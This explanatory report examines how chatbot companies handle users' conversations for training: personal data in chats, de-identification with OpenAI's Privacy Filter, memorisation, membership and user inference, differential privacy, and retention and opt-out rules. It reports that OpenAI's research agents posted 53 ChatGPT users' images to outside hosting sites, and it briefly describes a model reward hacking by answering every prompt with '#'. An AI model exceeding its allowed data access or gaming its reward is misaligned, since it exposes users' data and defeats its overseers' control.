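Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, uses this ability with a prompt that asks for five replies and their probabilities. When they asked for one story at a time beginning "Without a goodbye", three examples were all about a woman called Elara who vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With the new prompt, one story was about a friend's email, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

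By an automatic measure, the method increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Paid participants on the research platform Prolific also compared pairs of outputs, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer at a time | Plain list of several | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
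| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list gave nearly all of the benefit. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. The basic method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. The user also has to read five answers to choose one.

Rewording the request is easier but may achieve less than it seems to. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors in five new ways, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Measured similarity and the share of the most common idea both fell. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, so much of the change may have been in the wording rather than the ideas.

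Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting and similar measures can't solve the problem alone, because the loss is in the model's weights. But the only such measure they tested was switching off Olmo's written reasoning, which did not restore variety. On Tulu 3, verbalized sampling kept about two-thirds of the original variety in poems after DPO, while ordinary prompts kept less than a quarter.

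Heavy training can also weaken a model's response to such requests. Dierking and colleagues trained three models to favour one side of everyday value questions, such as individual choice over the group's wishes. The models increasingly gave that side's answer even when told to argue from the other. Mostly they could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the ability, while the models' default answers mostly stayed the same.

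## What personal data do the conversations contain, and can it be filtered out?

Personal data is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Chatbot users share a lot of it because explaining more about their situation gets them more useful answers. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) found the following in WildChat, the public collection of donated ChatGPT conversations.

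| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | A passport number |
| Health and drugs | A question about how much cannabis to put in a drink |
| Sexuality | A request for an erotic story that reveals what the user likes |
| Money | A question about a fee on a bank statement |
| Work secrets | An email about terms that a business contact has just accepted |
| Relationships | A quarrel over a video that a girlfriend posted |
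| Facts about others | A teacher's letter of recommendation, with the student's score |

The student in the last row may never have used a chatbot. Neither may the girlfriend or the business contact.

Users also upload material. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, includes files, images, audio, video and data from connected services in the "Content" that the company may train on. A photo of a rash can show a face, and listeners may recognise a speaker in a recording even if the speaker never gives a name. If users connect their phone contacts, OpenAI also collects details of people who don't use its services, though it lists these details separately from Content.

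Companies receive children's data when parents describe their children and when teenagers use chatbots. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the privacy policies of six American developers as of May 2025. Google trained on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in, and Microsoft did not train on the chats of signed-in users under 18. Anthropic barred under-18s but did not check ages. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and mentioned no separate rule for teenagers' chats, so the researchers concluded that these companies probably trained on those chats by default.

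A company can also infer facts that users never stated. Someone who asks which pushchair fits into a small car is probably expecting a baby in the family. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 notes saved by ChatGPT's memory feature and found that fewer than 5% were saved at the user's explicit request. Some notes recorded a passing symptom as a permanent condition.

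Even a rating is personal data while it is tied to an account, and OpenAI's policy lists feedback on replies among the usage data it collects. A thumbs-up for a reply that defends a political party, or a heart in a romantic role-play, reveals a preference that the user may never have stated. Removing the link to the account doesn't help much if the rated conversation itself identifies the user, because OpenAI may train on the full conversation.

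### How often do people disclose it?

Mireshghallah and colleagues took 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, with at most one from each internet address so that heavy users would not dominate. They searched the conversations for identifiers with a commercial detector from Microsoft, then used GPT-4 to label what each user was trying to do and whether the conversation touched on a sensitive topic. In spot checks, 89% of the task labels and 87% of the topic labels were correct.

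The detector found an identifier in over 70% of conversations. Almost 15% mentioned sensitive topics that such detectors aren't designed to detect, like sexual preferences or drug use. Identifiers appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, probably because people paste whole letters and files without removing the names.

The 70% figure isn't the share of conversations that exposed somebody, because most of the detections were names of people and organisations, and many of the people were characters in stories. In a later study, *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026), the researchers told their model to extract only facts about the users themselves, because WildChat contains so much fiction. But WildChat's creators had already used a rule-based tool to remove identifiers, so the tool had missed the real ones that Mireshghallah and colleagues found. WildChat's users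 may also be unusual, since some perhaps chose a free service that required no account because they had something to hide.

Newer studies use complete ChatGPT histories that people exported and donated afterwards, so the donors weren't writing for researchers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 regular users donated theirs. GPT-4o found personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns, mostly about places, family and friends, health, and business projects. People checked a sample of its labels and found 79% correct. Users disclosed personal data in more than 35% of turns when they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18–20% when they treated it as an adviser or assistant. The data runs from January 2023 to October 2025, and the share of participants who revealed something personal rose from 60–70% early in that period to more than 90% later.

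*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) reports a higher rate of messages containing personal data, 34.5% of 1.24 million. Its donors lived in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and its 20 categories include habits and moods, which may explain part of the difference. Of the flagged messages, a quarter concerned work or education, 4% concerned physical health, and just under 2% (about 8,000) contained account credentials. Only 1.5% stated an age, so a filter that looked for explicit descriptions of the user would find little.

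Zaman and Hoque searched 179,057 conversations from the same donation drive for health information and found it in 21%. Two-thirds of these carried a low risk, for instance because someone gave their age when asking for fitness advice. But 3.6% of all conversations, about 6,500, posed a high or extreme risk, often because they mentioned a stigmatised condition or a particular hospital.

Paid volunteers supplied the newer data and language models did most of the counting, so these rates may not hold for all users. But at these rates, personal data is too common for a company to remove it by discarding a few chats.

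### How filtering works

De-identification means removing or masking names and other identifiers. A company can combine several methods:

1. Pattern matching looks for text with a fixed shape. An email address, for example, has an @ sign followed by a domain. This is fast and predictable, but it misses "maya at example dot com", and no pattern can tell whether "Rose" is a woman or a flower.
2. A trained detector uses the surrounding words to decide. In "Rose called me last night", it can recognise a name.
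3. Software then replaces each item with a placeholder such as "[PERSON]" or with an invented substitute.
4. The company separates the text from the user's account.
5. A language model can also rewrite the whole chat, so that the company trains on a synthetic version.

Invented substitutes hide a missed name better than placeholders do. If the software replaces nine names and misses the tenth, the real name stands out among nine placeholders, but a reader can't tell it apart from nine invented names. However, substitutes can introduce errors. For example, a false date of birth might make a 70-year-old patient appear to be 30, an age for which the chatbot's advice was wrong.

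Separating a chat from its account doesn't protect people whom the text itself identifies. Protection also depends on whether the company keeps a common code on all chats by the same user, because someone could use it to combine a job mentioned in one chat with an illness mentioned in another. OpenAI didn't specify whether it keeps such a code in its August 2025 outline of this step. Once OpenAI has de-identified a copy of a chat and disconnected it from the account, the user can no longer remove that copy by deleting the chat.

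### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In August 2025, OpenAI described an internal tool called Privacy Filter, which masks personal information in training data. On 22 April 2026, it published a version that anyone can download, along with a detailed model card (OpenAI, 2026). This version has 1.5 billion weights, uses only 50 million of them for any one token, and can run on a laptop.

Privacy Filter began as a small language model trained to predict the next token. OpenAI replaced its last layer so that it labels text instead of writing it. In each layer, a token can now draw on the 128 tokens before it and the 128 after it, so a phrase such as "is my home number" can help the model label the number even if the phrase comes after it.

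The filter recognises eight kinds of item: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each kind has four labels, which mark the beginning, inside or end of an item, or an item of a single token. One more label marks ordinary text, making 33 in total. In "Ask Ana Reyes today", "Ana" should get the label for the beginning of a name, "Reyes" the label for the end, and the other words the label for ordinary text. (Real tokens can be shorter than words.) The model gives every token a probability for each label. A second step then picks the best sequence of labels for the whole text and rules out impossible ones, such as a name that ends without having begun.

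The precision of such a filter is the share of the text it flags that is personal, and its recall is the share of the personal text that it flags. On PII-Masking-300k, a large set of artificial examples, OpenAI reports a precision of 94.0% and a recall of 98.0%. After OpenAI corrected the test for missing labels, precision rose to 96.8% and recall was almost unchanged at 98.1%.

These figures are calculated per token, so if the filter masks most of a long address but leaves the house number, most of the address still counts towards its score. OpenAI's breakdown by language, which appears to count whole items, gives a recall of 94% for Dutch and 96–97% for the other five languages.

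Harder tests gave much lower scores:

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Standard examples | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| Clue just before the item ("my number is …") | 95.1% | 86.3% |
| Clue just after the item | 86.9% | 70.5% |
| Item with no clue | 81.6% | 58.4% |
| Numbers written out as words | 71.5% | 67.4% |
| Unusual spacing | 69.9% | 63.1% |
| Medical and legal questions | 41.4% | 79.5% |

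The test without clues may be relevant to chats because a user who has just been asked for a phone number may type only the number. If the software checks each message separately, it processes the number without the question. The filter found only 32% of phone numbers that had no clue, and only 41% of addresses even when a clue came before them.

The filter's low precision on medical and legal questions is partly due to the test, which counts only the writer's own details as personal and so treats masking other people's details as an error. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the available training examples, the filter reached 96% on both precision and recall. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version itself, so its results on ChatGPT conversations could be better than the published model's.

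A filter that finds 98% of identifiers still misses 20,000 in every million, and one that finds 58% misses about 420,000. If a chat contains ten identifiers and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, about 18% of such chats will keep at least one. A single missed name can be enough to link the rest of the conversation to a person.

OpenAI also warns that the filter may overlook uncommon names and regional naming customs, so people whose names are rare in the training data get less protection. Users can set it to mask more, but it then removes more harmless text. That can damage the data. For example, OpenAI suspected that missing names and dates had made accurate replies look like fabrications.

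OpenAI says Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool and recommends human review for sensitive material such as medical and legal texts. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), which describes another recent detector, also advises against relying on that detector alone.

### When the names are gone

None of Privacy Filter's eight categories covers a job or an illness. In this invented example, the filter has masked both people's names but left the user's job, town and illness: "I'm [PERSON], a midwife in Norbridge. In March I found out I have multiple sclerosis, and my manager, [PERSON], wants me off night shifts."

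Suppose Norbridge has 12 midwives and one person in 500 has the disease. The expected number of other midwives in town with the disease is 11/500, or about 0.02, so the message almost certainly fits only one woman. A colleague who knows she has stopped working nights could learn her diagnosis from the message. The colleague would also recognise the manager, who took no part in the conversation.

Masking the town helps, but may not be enough to hide her identity. In a country with 30,000 midwives, about 60 would have the disease. If the chat also mentions that she has twins and trained abroad, and each is true of one midwife in ten, the expected number who match every detail falls to 0.6. A detector that judges one item at a time would miss this, because no single detail identifies her.

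Zaman and Hoque found the same kind of combination in ChatGPT's memory. One note, which they altered for publication, described a 52-year-old who ran a family farm and attended a local programme for severe depression. King and colleagues cite reporters who spoke to contractors reviewing conversations for Meta. The contractors routinely saw identifiable information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

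Writing style and subject matter also reveal some personal information. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then had a language model guess the gender and country of 1,057 donors from the remaining messages. It got the country right for about 81% of them, compared with 43% for always guessing India, the most common country. Language made some of these guesses easy, since Brazilians mostly write in Portuguese. The model guessed gender correctly for about 76%, only ten percentage points better than always guessing "male".

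Neither trait identifies anyone, but each narrows down who the user could be, and wrong guesses can also do harm. The model misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they asked about technical subjects, and did not correctly guess the age of anyone aged 45 or over. A company that used such guesses to choose advertisements or tailor replies would base them on the wrong gender or age for many people.

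### Rewriting chats

Rewriting can deal with details that have no label. A language model could turn the midwife into a nurse in another town with a different long-term illness, who asks how to discuss night shifts with her manager. Zaman and Hoque similarly prepared examples for publication by having a model replace ages, cities, hospitals and personal backgrounds with realistic invented ones, while keeping the wording, tone and medical context.

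If a rewritten chat keeps an unusual dispute at work, the midwife's colleagues may still recognise it, but changing too many details may teach the model something false. In the ibuprofen chat, replacing lisinopril with a different medicine could make the pharmacist's warning wrong. The user's thumbs-down would then apply to a reply that no longer contains the mistake. A company could instead generate new chats from a general description, such as "health workers with a chronic illness ask about shifts". These would reveal less about any one person but would lose much of the realistic detail that makes user data valuable.

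OpenAI says it increasingly trains on synthetic data and that such data may help protect privacy. It has not said that it rewrites users' chats before training on them.

### What companies say they remove

King and colleagues read 28 documents from the six developers. Only Microsoft listed what it removed from chats before training: names, phone numbers, device and account identifiers, postal and email addresses, and "sensitive personal data". It also said it blurred faces in images and did not train on the contents of uploaded files. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that they might de-identify data, but did not list what they would remove. Amazon, Google and Meta did not say whether they de-identified chats for training.

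Those three companies may still have filtered some data, and King and colleagues acknowledge that some may do more than they disclose, but they object that users can't tell. Microsoft's list is also unclear about how much health information the company removes as "sensitive personal data", since medical chats need some of it to be useful for training.

OpenAI has since published more about its filter than about how it uses it. It says that a fine-tuned version is part of its "privacy-preserving workflows", but not whether every chat passes through it before training. OpenAI says in *Consumer privacy* that it works to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible", but acknowledges in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that some of the data may still include personal information. In its August 2026 policy for Europe, OpenAI promises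 not to try to re-identify de-identified data unless the law requires it, which suggests that re-identification may be possible. None of these documents gives the share of identifiers that the filter misses in ChatGPT users' own conversations.

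## Can training on conversations expose them to others?

Once a company has set a conversation aside for training, other people could learn about it in three ways. The trained model might repeat part of it or respond in a way that reveals whose data the company used. Staff or contractors might read it, or the systems that store it might leak it. Filtering out names beforehand limits the harm in all three cases but doesn't prevent any of them. Most research is about exposure through the model, but the leak of ChatGPT users' images that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 came from the company's research systems.

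### What counts as memorisation

Memorisation means that a model has stored particular training text in a form that someone can recover or detect. Suppose a chat contains the words "My manager's direct line is", followed by a phone number. If someone gives the model those words and it continues with the right number, it has probably memorised the number. But a match isn't always proof, because any capable model will continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", whether or not that sentence was in its training data.

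In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) used a control model that had never trained on the examples being tested. They counted an example as memorised only if the trained model reproduced its continuation and the control model did not. They allowed small errors, such as up to 20 wrong characters in a 200-character passage. They excluded very short continuations and ones that the model could copy from the prompt.

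Larger models memorise more, and repetition in the training data also increases memorisation, according to earlier work cited in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023). Extra passes through the training data have a similar effect because they repeat every chat. Users also repeat text when they paste the same CV or email signature into dozens of chats. Removing near-duplicates and capping the number of prompts from each customer, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, should therefore reduce memorisation. Models can also forget what they memorised early in training.

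### What survives preference training

Pappu and colleagues tested how much a model memorises at each stage of post-training. They used 6,554 short computer programs written by another AI model, so no real person's data was at risk. They invented 100 file paths that resembled personal information, such as a folder belonging to a named researcher, and inserted one into each of 1,489 of the programs, so that each path appeared in about 15. They mainly tested Gemini Nano-1, a small Google model with 1.8 billion weights.

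| How the team used the examples | Ordinary examples memorised | Invented file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training a reward model, which then trained the chatbot model | 0.9% | 0% |
| Preference training without a reward model | 18.2–19.5% | 0.6% |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | under 0.5% | – |

Direct fine-tuning corrects the model at every token of an example, so the model can learn the whole text. A reward model provides only one number per reply, which can convey little of a name or an address. The prompts used in reinforcement learning were also fairly safe from exposure, even after 70 passes through the data.

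The third row shows results for Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO, on two Gemma models instead of Gemini Nano-1, so part of the difference between the rows may be due to the models. The method also reproduced almost none of the file paths, which is hard to reconcile with its high score on ordinary examples. The low figures for reward models are more reliable because they also appeared with larger models, a second set of code and two collections of ordinary text.

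Reinforcement learning does not reliably erase what a model memorised earlier. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned a model until it had memorised 319 of the ordinary examples, then trained it further with a reward model that had never seen them. Between 43% and 47% of the 319 remained memorised. (The paper's abstract speaks of a majority, but these figures are just under half.)

How often the model reproduced the file paths after reinforcement learning depended on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The fine-tuned model reproduced them 54.8% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the rate was still 54.8% with a strong penalty, but 46.8% with a medium one and 12.6% with a weak one. Weakening the penalty to protect privacy also makes reward hacking more likely. In one run with the weak penalty, the model ended up answering every prompt with "#", the symbol that starts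 a comment in Python. Comments were common in the examples the reward model had learned to favour.

The risk to a chatbot user therefore depends on what the company does with the chat. If Meta uses a heart only to train a reward model, the chatbot is unlikely to repeat the conversation. The risk is probably much higher if a company fine-tunes the chatbot on a corrected version of the ibuprofen chat, or trains on it with a method like DPO. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which of these rates is closest to ChatGPT's without knowing how the company turns chats into training examples.

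Reward models also retain something about the people whose ratings they train on. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small model 25 times on different selections of users, so that each pair of replies was in the training data for 20 versions and absent for five. They compared how well the two groups predicted the user's choice. Large differences were rare, because the models could predict most choices without training on them. But in one of the two datasets, the models did much worse on unseen choices by people with no more than a secondary education, and the researchers conclude that the models had memorised this trait of the users. In this sense, a reward model stores which reply somebody preferred, and a chatbot's users have no direct access to the reward model.

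### Do models keep copies of their training data?

On its help page about how it develops ChatGPT, OpenAI states that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from. This is true in the sense that the weights contain no folder of chats that an employee could open and search. Pappu and colleagues likewise write that they don't mean a model "contains" its training data in the sense that anyone could retrieve any example they like.

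But the statement is misleading if users take it to mean that a model can't reproduce their words. A model that reproduces half of the file paths it trained on must hold that information in its weights. OpenAI acknowledges that its models sometimes repeat training text. Whether such a model is personal data is a separate legal question.

The usual tests may also miss a lot. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) generated a million samples from OLMo 2, a 13-billion-weight open model whose developers publish its training data. For each sample, they looked for the closest match among the 939,000 examples used for supervised fine-tuning, comparing the texts by both characters and meaning.

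One sample was a multiple-choice maths problem with the same question and answer as a training example and nearly the same working, but different wrong options. It scored 0.986 out of 1 for similarity in meaning but 0.699 for matching characters, below the usual threshold of 0.9, so a standard test would not have counted it as memorised. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of the data that can be recovered from such models. They also recovered data from a second open model, which was trained with reinforcement learning.

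The right measure of privacy risk depends on what the text contains. A phone number with two wrong digits exposes nobody, even if the sentence around it has the same meaning. But a loose paraphrase of the Norbridge midwife's story could identify her, and a character-based test like Pappu and colleagues' would not count it. Their 0.9% figure for reward models could therefore be too low for stories of this kind.

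Neither study shows that anyone can get chats out of ChatGPT. Barbero and colleagues recovered maths problems and similar material that was already public, and their method needs more control over the input than companies normally give users of closed models. According to OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence*, people can ask the company to remove verifiable personal data from its models' outputs. But people can only ask if they know the model reveals something about them, and blocking an output doesn't necessarily change the model's weights.

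### Can anyone tell whose chats a company used?

A model that never repeats a chat may still reveal that the chat was in its training data. Membership inference tests whether one exact text was in that data, and researchers are still refining it for fine-tuned models, as in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026). The tester must already have the text, so the method is more useful for audits than for spying on strangers.

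User inference requires less. The tester has a few other things the person wrote and wants to know whether any of that person's writing was in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues calculated how probable the fine-tuned model finds each of these texts and compared the result with a reference model that had not trained on the person's data. The score is the average of:

log [p(text under the fine-tuned model) / p(text under the reference model)]

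A high score suggests that fine-tuning made the model better at predicting this person's writing in particular. Kandpal and colleagues tried the test on small GPT-Neo models fine-tuned on Reddit comments, news articles and emails from the energy company Enron. The test's success varied by dataset and was sometimes nearly perfect. Adding the same feature, such as an email signature, to all of a person's texts improved a standard measure of the test's accuracy by up to 40%.

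The test works best on people who contributed a lot of data or whose writing is very different from everyone else's. Kandpal and colleagues derived limits for an ideal case where each model perfectly matches its training data. If a person supplied a share α of the data, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their writing and everyone else's, their expected score is above log α + KL. Someone whose data was not used would score 0.

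With a share of one in a million, log α is −13.8. If the person's messages differ from other people's by a divergence of 20, the expected score is above 6.2, and the person stands out among a million others. With a divergence of 5, the formula guarantees nothing. Real models don't match their data this closely, so the example shows who is most exposed but can't be used to predict how often the test would succeed.

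A large chatbot is a harder target than these small models. The Enron set contained about 91,000 emails from only 136 senders, or nearly 700 each, whereas one chatbot user contributes a tiny share of the training data. The tester also needs the model's exact probabilities for a text, which chat apps don't display. Even a successful test would often reveal little. If a company trains on most users' chats by default, a manager who discovers that it used the midwife's chats learns only that she uses the chatbot. The disclosure would be far more serious if the company had fine-tuned a model only on chats from people with multiple sclerosis, because her presence in the data would then reveal her diagnosis.

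Kandpal and colleagues also tried several defences, such as removing a person's duplicate texts, stopping training early and limiting how much each person contributes, but all of them helped only partly. Limiting contributions is practical only for companies with many users, such as chatbot companies.

### A guarantee against leaks from the model

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of training. Imagine that a company trains a model twice, once with all of the midwife's chats and once without any of them. Training involves chance, so each run could produce many different models. The guarantee is that, for any set of possible results:

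P(result with her chats) ≤ e^ε × P(result without them) + δ

The same must hold with the two runs swapped, and for every other user. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. If δ (delta) is zero, studying the model can change an observer's odds that her chats were in the data by at most a factor of e^ε. The table shows the most an observer could learn, starting from two levels of suspicion.

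| ε | Largest change in the odds | Starting from a 50% suspicion | Starting from a 1% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee would, in the worst case, allow an attacker to go from a vague suspicion to near certainty. Known attacks usually achieve much less, so a model trained at ε = 8 may be hard to attack in practice. But a company that advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε has promised very little.

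The value of δ also has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of users. A system that published each user's full history with a probability of one in a million would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001. With 100 million users, it would expose about 100 of them.

A company must also decide what counts as one unit of protected data. Many methods protect a single training example, such as one chat. If ε is 1 per chat and the midwife has ten chats in the data, the combined limit is ε = 10, and the odds can change by a factor of 22,000. Kandpal and colleagues found that example-level protection gave some defence against user inference but was not designed for people who contribute many texts. User-level protection treats everything the midwife wrote as one unit, but it doesn't fully protect her if five colleagues also tell the chatbot about her illness, because each colleague's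 chats count as a separate unit.

In the standard method, software works out how each user's data would change the model's weights and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit. It then sums the changes and adds enough random noise to hide any one user's contribution. Both the limit and the noise reduce quality, because the model learns less from unusual users and less accurately from everyone. With ten times as many users in each training step, the same noise is a tenth as large relative to the average change, so a company with a huge user base can protect its users with less loss of quality, although this takes more computing power.

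Training a whole model with differential privacy can greatly reduce its performance. Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights released in September 2025, has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2. By Google's comparison, it performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee protects stretches of 1,024 tokens, which is weaker than protecting a person. Fine-tuning this way should reduce performance less, since the model has already learned most of its language from other text. Google researchers reported fine-tuning with user-level protection in 2024, but only on models with hundreds of millions of weights, so the loss for a large modern chatbot remains uncertain.

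Google has used user-level protection for the small models that suggest the next word in its Gboard phone keyboard. No major chatbot company appears to have announced that it trains on users' chats with this protection. OpenAI's published safeguards reduce the risk of exposure but do not set a limit on it.

### People who read the chats

Differential privacy also doesn't protect conversations from the people who can open the originals. The contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily read whole chats, with some details masked. A model might at most repeat a fragment of the midwife's story to someone who happened to enter the right words, while a reviewer reads the whole story and may know her.

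The chance that a reviewer will read any particular chat is probably small, but reviewers may still read many chats in total. If 300 reviewers each read 100 chats per working day (guessed figures, for illustration), they would read about 7.5 million a year, nearly all from people they don't know. The danger is greater for public figures, people in small communities and anyone who pasted in a password.

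Reviewers also read conversations for reasons other than training. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes using automated tools and human review to find content that may break the law or the company's terms. Opting out of training is unlikely to prevent this review, because it has a different purpose. Its safety depends on how many people have access, how much of a chat they can see, whether they can copy it, and whether the company logs what they open. Users have little information about any of these.

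### The 53 images

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on public image-hosting sites. The agents had access to training and evaluation data in OpenAI's research environment and sent some of it to outside services. OpenAI found 53 cases and wrote that this was "not an appropriate use of this data" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*). It was reportedly the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*).

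The agents apparently took the images from OpenAI's stored training data, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, so this leak did not involve memorisation. Differential privacy would not have prevented it, because that technique protects what a model learns, not the stored files.

Mills wrote that the images came from people who had not opted out of training. *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP published by Geo News, says they had authorised the use of their data. But ChatGPT trains on consumer accounts by default, so some of these people may never have made a choice.

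OpenAI had removed account details from the data and run a version of its Privacy Filter on it. The published version works on text, so it could not hide a face or a living room in a photo. OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people. Constantin reported that three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters the company's anonymised data may still contain personal details.

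De-identification also means that OpenAI can no longer link the images to accounts, so it cannot identify or directly notify the users concerned, according to Begeek's *Des images d’utilisateurs d’OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (2026). A ChatGPT user who had uploaded a photo could learn of the leak from the news, but not whether their photo was among the 53. OpenAI did notify dozens of outside organisations, but as part of a wider review of websites and services that its agents may have affected.

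The hosting sites did not list the links to the images publicly, so a stranger is less likely to have come across them, but anyone who had or guessed a link might have been able to open it. By the time of the disclosure, the hosting companies had helped OpenAI remove most of the images. OpenAI was still working on the rest on 28 September.

Most reports took the 53 cases to mean 53 images, but The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) raised the possibility that they were 53 users, each perhaps with several images. OpenAI would not say when the agents had posted the images, only that it was before the company tightened security in its research environment in August. It had found the cases while searching an enormous volume of activity logs and expected to keep searching for months, so the count could still rise.

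## What do users agree to, and how long are their conversations kept?

The 53 leaked images came from people who had not opted out of training, and most chatbot companies treat not opting out as permission. OpenAI's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on by default in personal accounts, according to the company's *Data controls in ChatGPT* as of 4 November 2026. OpenAI therefore considers a user who never opens the settings menu to have agreed. Companies differ in what users agree to and in what happens if they refuse.

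### Six companies' rules

The table covers ordinary adult accounts. The date beside a company's name applies to its whole row, except where a cell has its own date.

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* are separate help pages that explain storage. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers Gemini, and Microsoft has a support page with common questions about Copilot. xAI's equivalent page for Grok dates from 2025 but was still online in June 2026. Meta's rules are the hardest to establish. The company confirms that it trains on people's interactions with its AI, but the clearest statement about opting out is in Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024), which reported that only users in Brazil and Europe could do so.

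| Company | Trains on consumer chats by default? | How to refuse | What refusal leaves out | How long chats stay | Human review | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Nov 2026 | Yes | Data controls, or Temporary Chat | Rated conversations; older chats (Aug 2026); Daybreak sessions | Training on or off: until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days. De-identified copies can stay | Yes. Refusal stops review for model improvement only (Oct 2026) | No training unless the organisation opts in |
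| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes, through a pre-set switch (Aug 2025) | Privacy settings, or Incognito chats | Rated and flagged chats (Aug 2025); training already under way | On: up to 5 years, de-identified. Off: up to 30 days after deletion | Retention page gives no rule | Outside the consumer training terms (Aug 2025) |
| Google, June–July 2026 | Yes (May 2025) | Turn off Keep Activity, or use temporary chats | Feedback and the last 24 hours of chats; safety review; anonymised data | On: 18 months unless changed. Off: 72 hours. Reviewed chats: up to 3 years | Yes, and for safety even after refusal | Other terms may apply |
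| Meta, March 2026 | Yes | No opt-out outside Brazil and Europe (Nov 2024) | Chats can be deleted, but only future training stops (Nov 2024) | No fixed period (May 2025) | Yes (2023) | Training-data page gives no separate rule |
| Microsoft, Aug 2026 | Yes, except in six countries | Copilot settings | Earlier chats; human review | On or off: 18 months unless deleted sooner | Yes, with no opt-out | No training |
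| xAI, May 2025 | Yes | "Improve the model" setting, or Private Chat | Feedback; earlier chats; signed-out use in some regions | On or off: until deleted, then up to 30 days. De-identified copies can stay | Yes, by a limited number of staff | No training |

Users who refuse training give up more at Google than at OpenAI or Microsoft, which let them switch off training and keep their chat history. Google's Keep Activity setting controls both, so turning off training also turns off chat history. It also disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace, so someone who wants the chatbot to search their email has to leave training on for their ordinary chats.

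Opting out of training once may not cover all of a company's products. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has its own setting for training on the surrounding files, and ChatGPT's voice mode has another. Someone who uses Grok both in its own app and on the social network X has to opt out in both. The X setting covers the user's posts as well as their chats, according to instructions from AARP, the American association for older people.

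Companies also change their rules. In May 2025, Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training, according to King and colleagues. By August 2026, it listed uploaded images and files among its training data and promised to remove identifying details first. A user who read the earlier version and began uploading bank statements could easily have missed the change. Meta may be moving toward stronger privacy with its newer assistant, Muse. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reported in September that privacy is central to how the company presents Muse, but that is a marketing position, and the table covers Meta's older AI features.

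OpenAI says its staff or contractors may open a chat to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters or improve models. Opting out removes only the last of these reasons. Google explains more clearly than most companies how human review feeds into training. Its reviewers judge whether a reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one, and Google uses the suggestions to improve its models.

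Most business customers are opted out of training by default. OpenAI uses an organisation's feedback, test data or text sent through its developer service only if the organisation volunteers it. King and colleagues object to giving businesses by default what consumers have to ask for. Under these rules, a solo therapist who pays for ChatGPT Plus is a consumer, regardless of what she types into it.

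### What a refusal doesn't stop

**Rated conversations.** Opting out doesn't stop OpenAI from training on a conversation that the user rates. When a user sends Google feedback with Keep Activity off, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads and material from connected apps. If the woman who asked about ibuprofen rated a recipe in the evening, Google would also collect the question about her blood pressure that she asked at breakfast. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years.

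Anthropic keeps rated conversations for five years, and King and colleagues list feedback among the company's sources of training data. xAI warns that it may train on feedback from people who have opted out, but doesn't say whether "feedback" includes the conversation. Microsoft invites feedback, and its page mentions no such exception.

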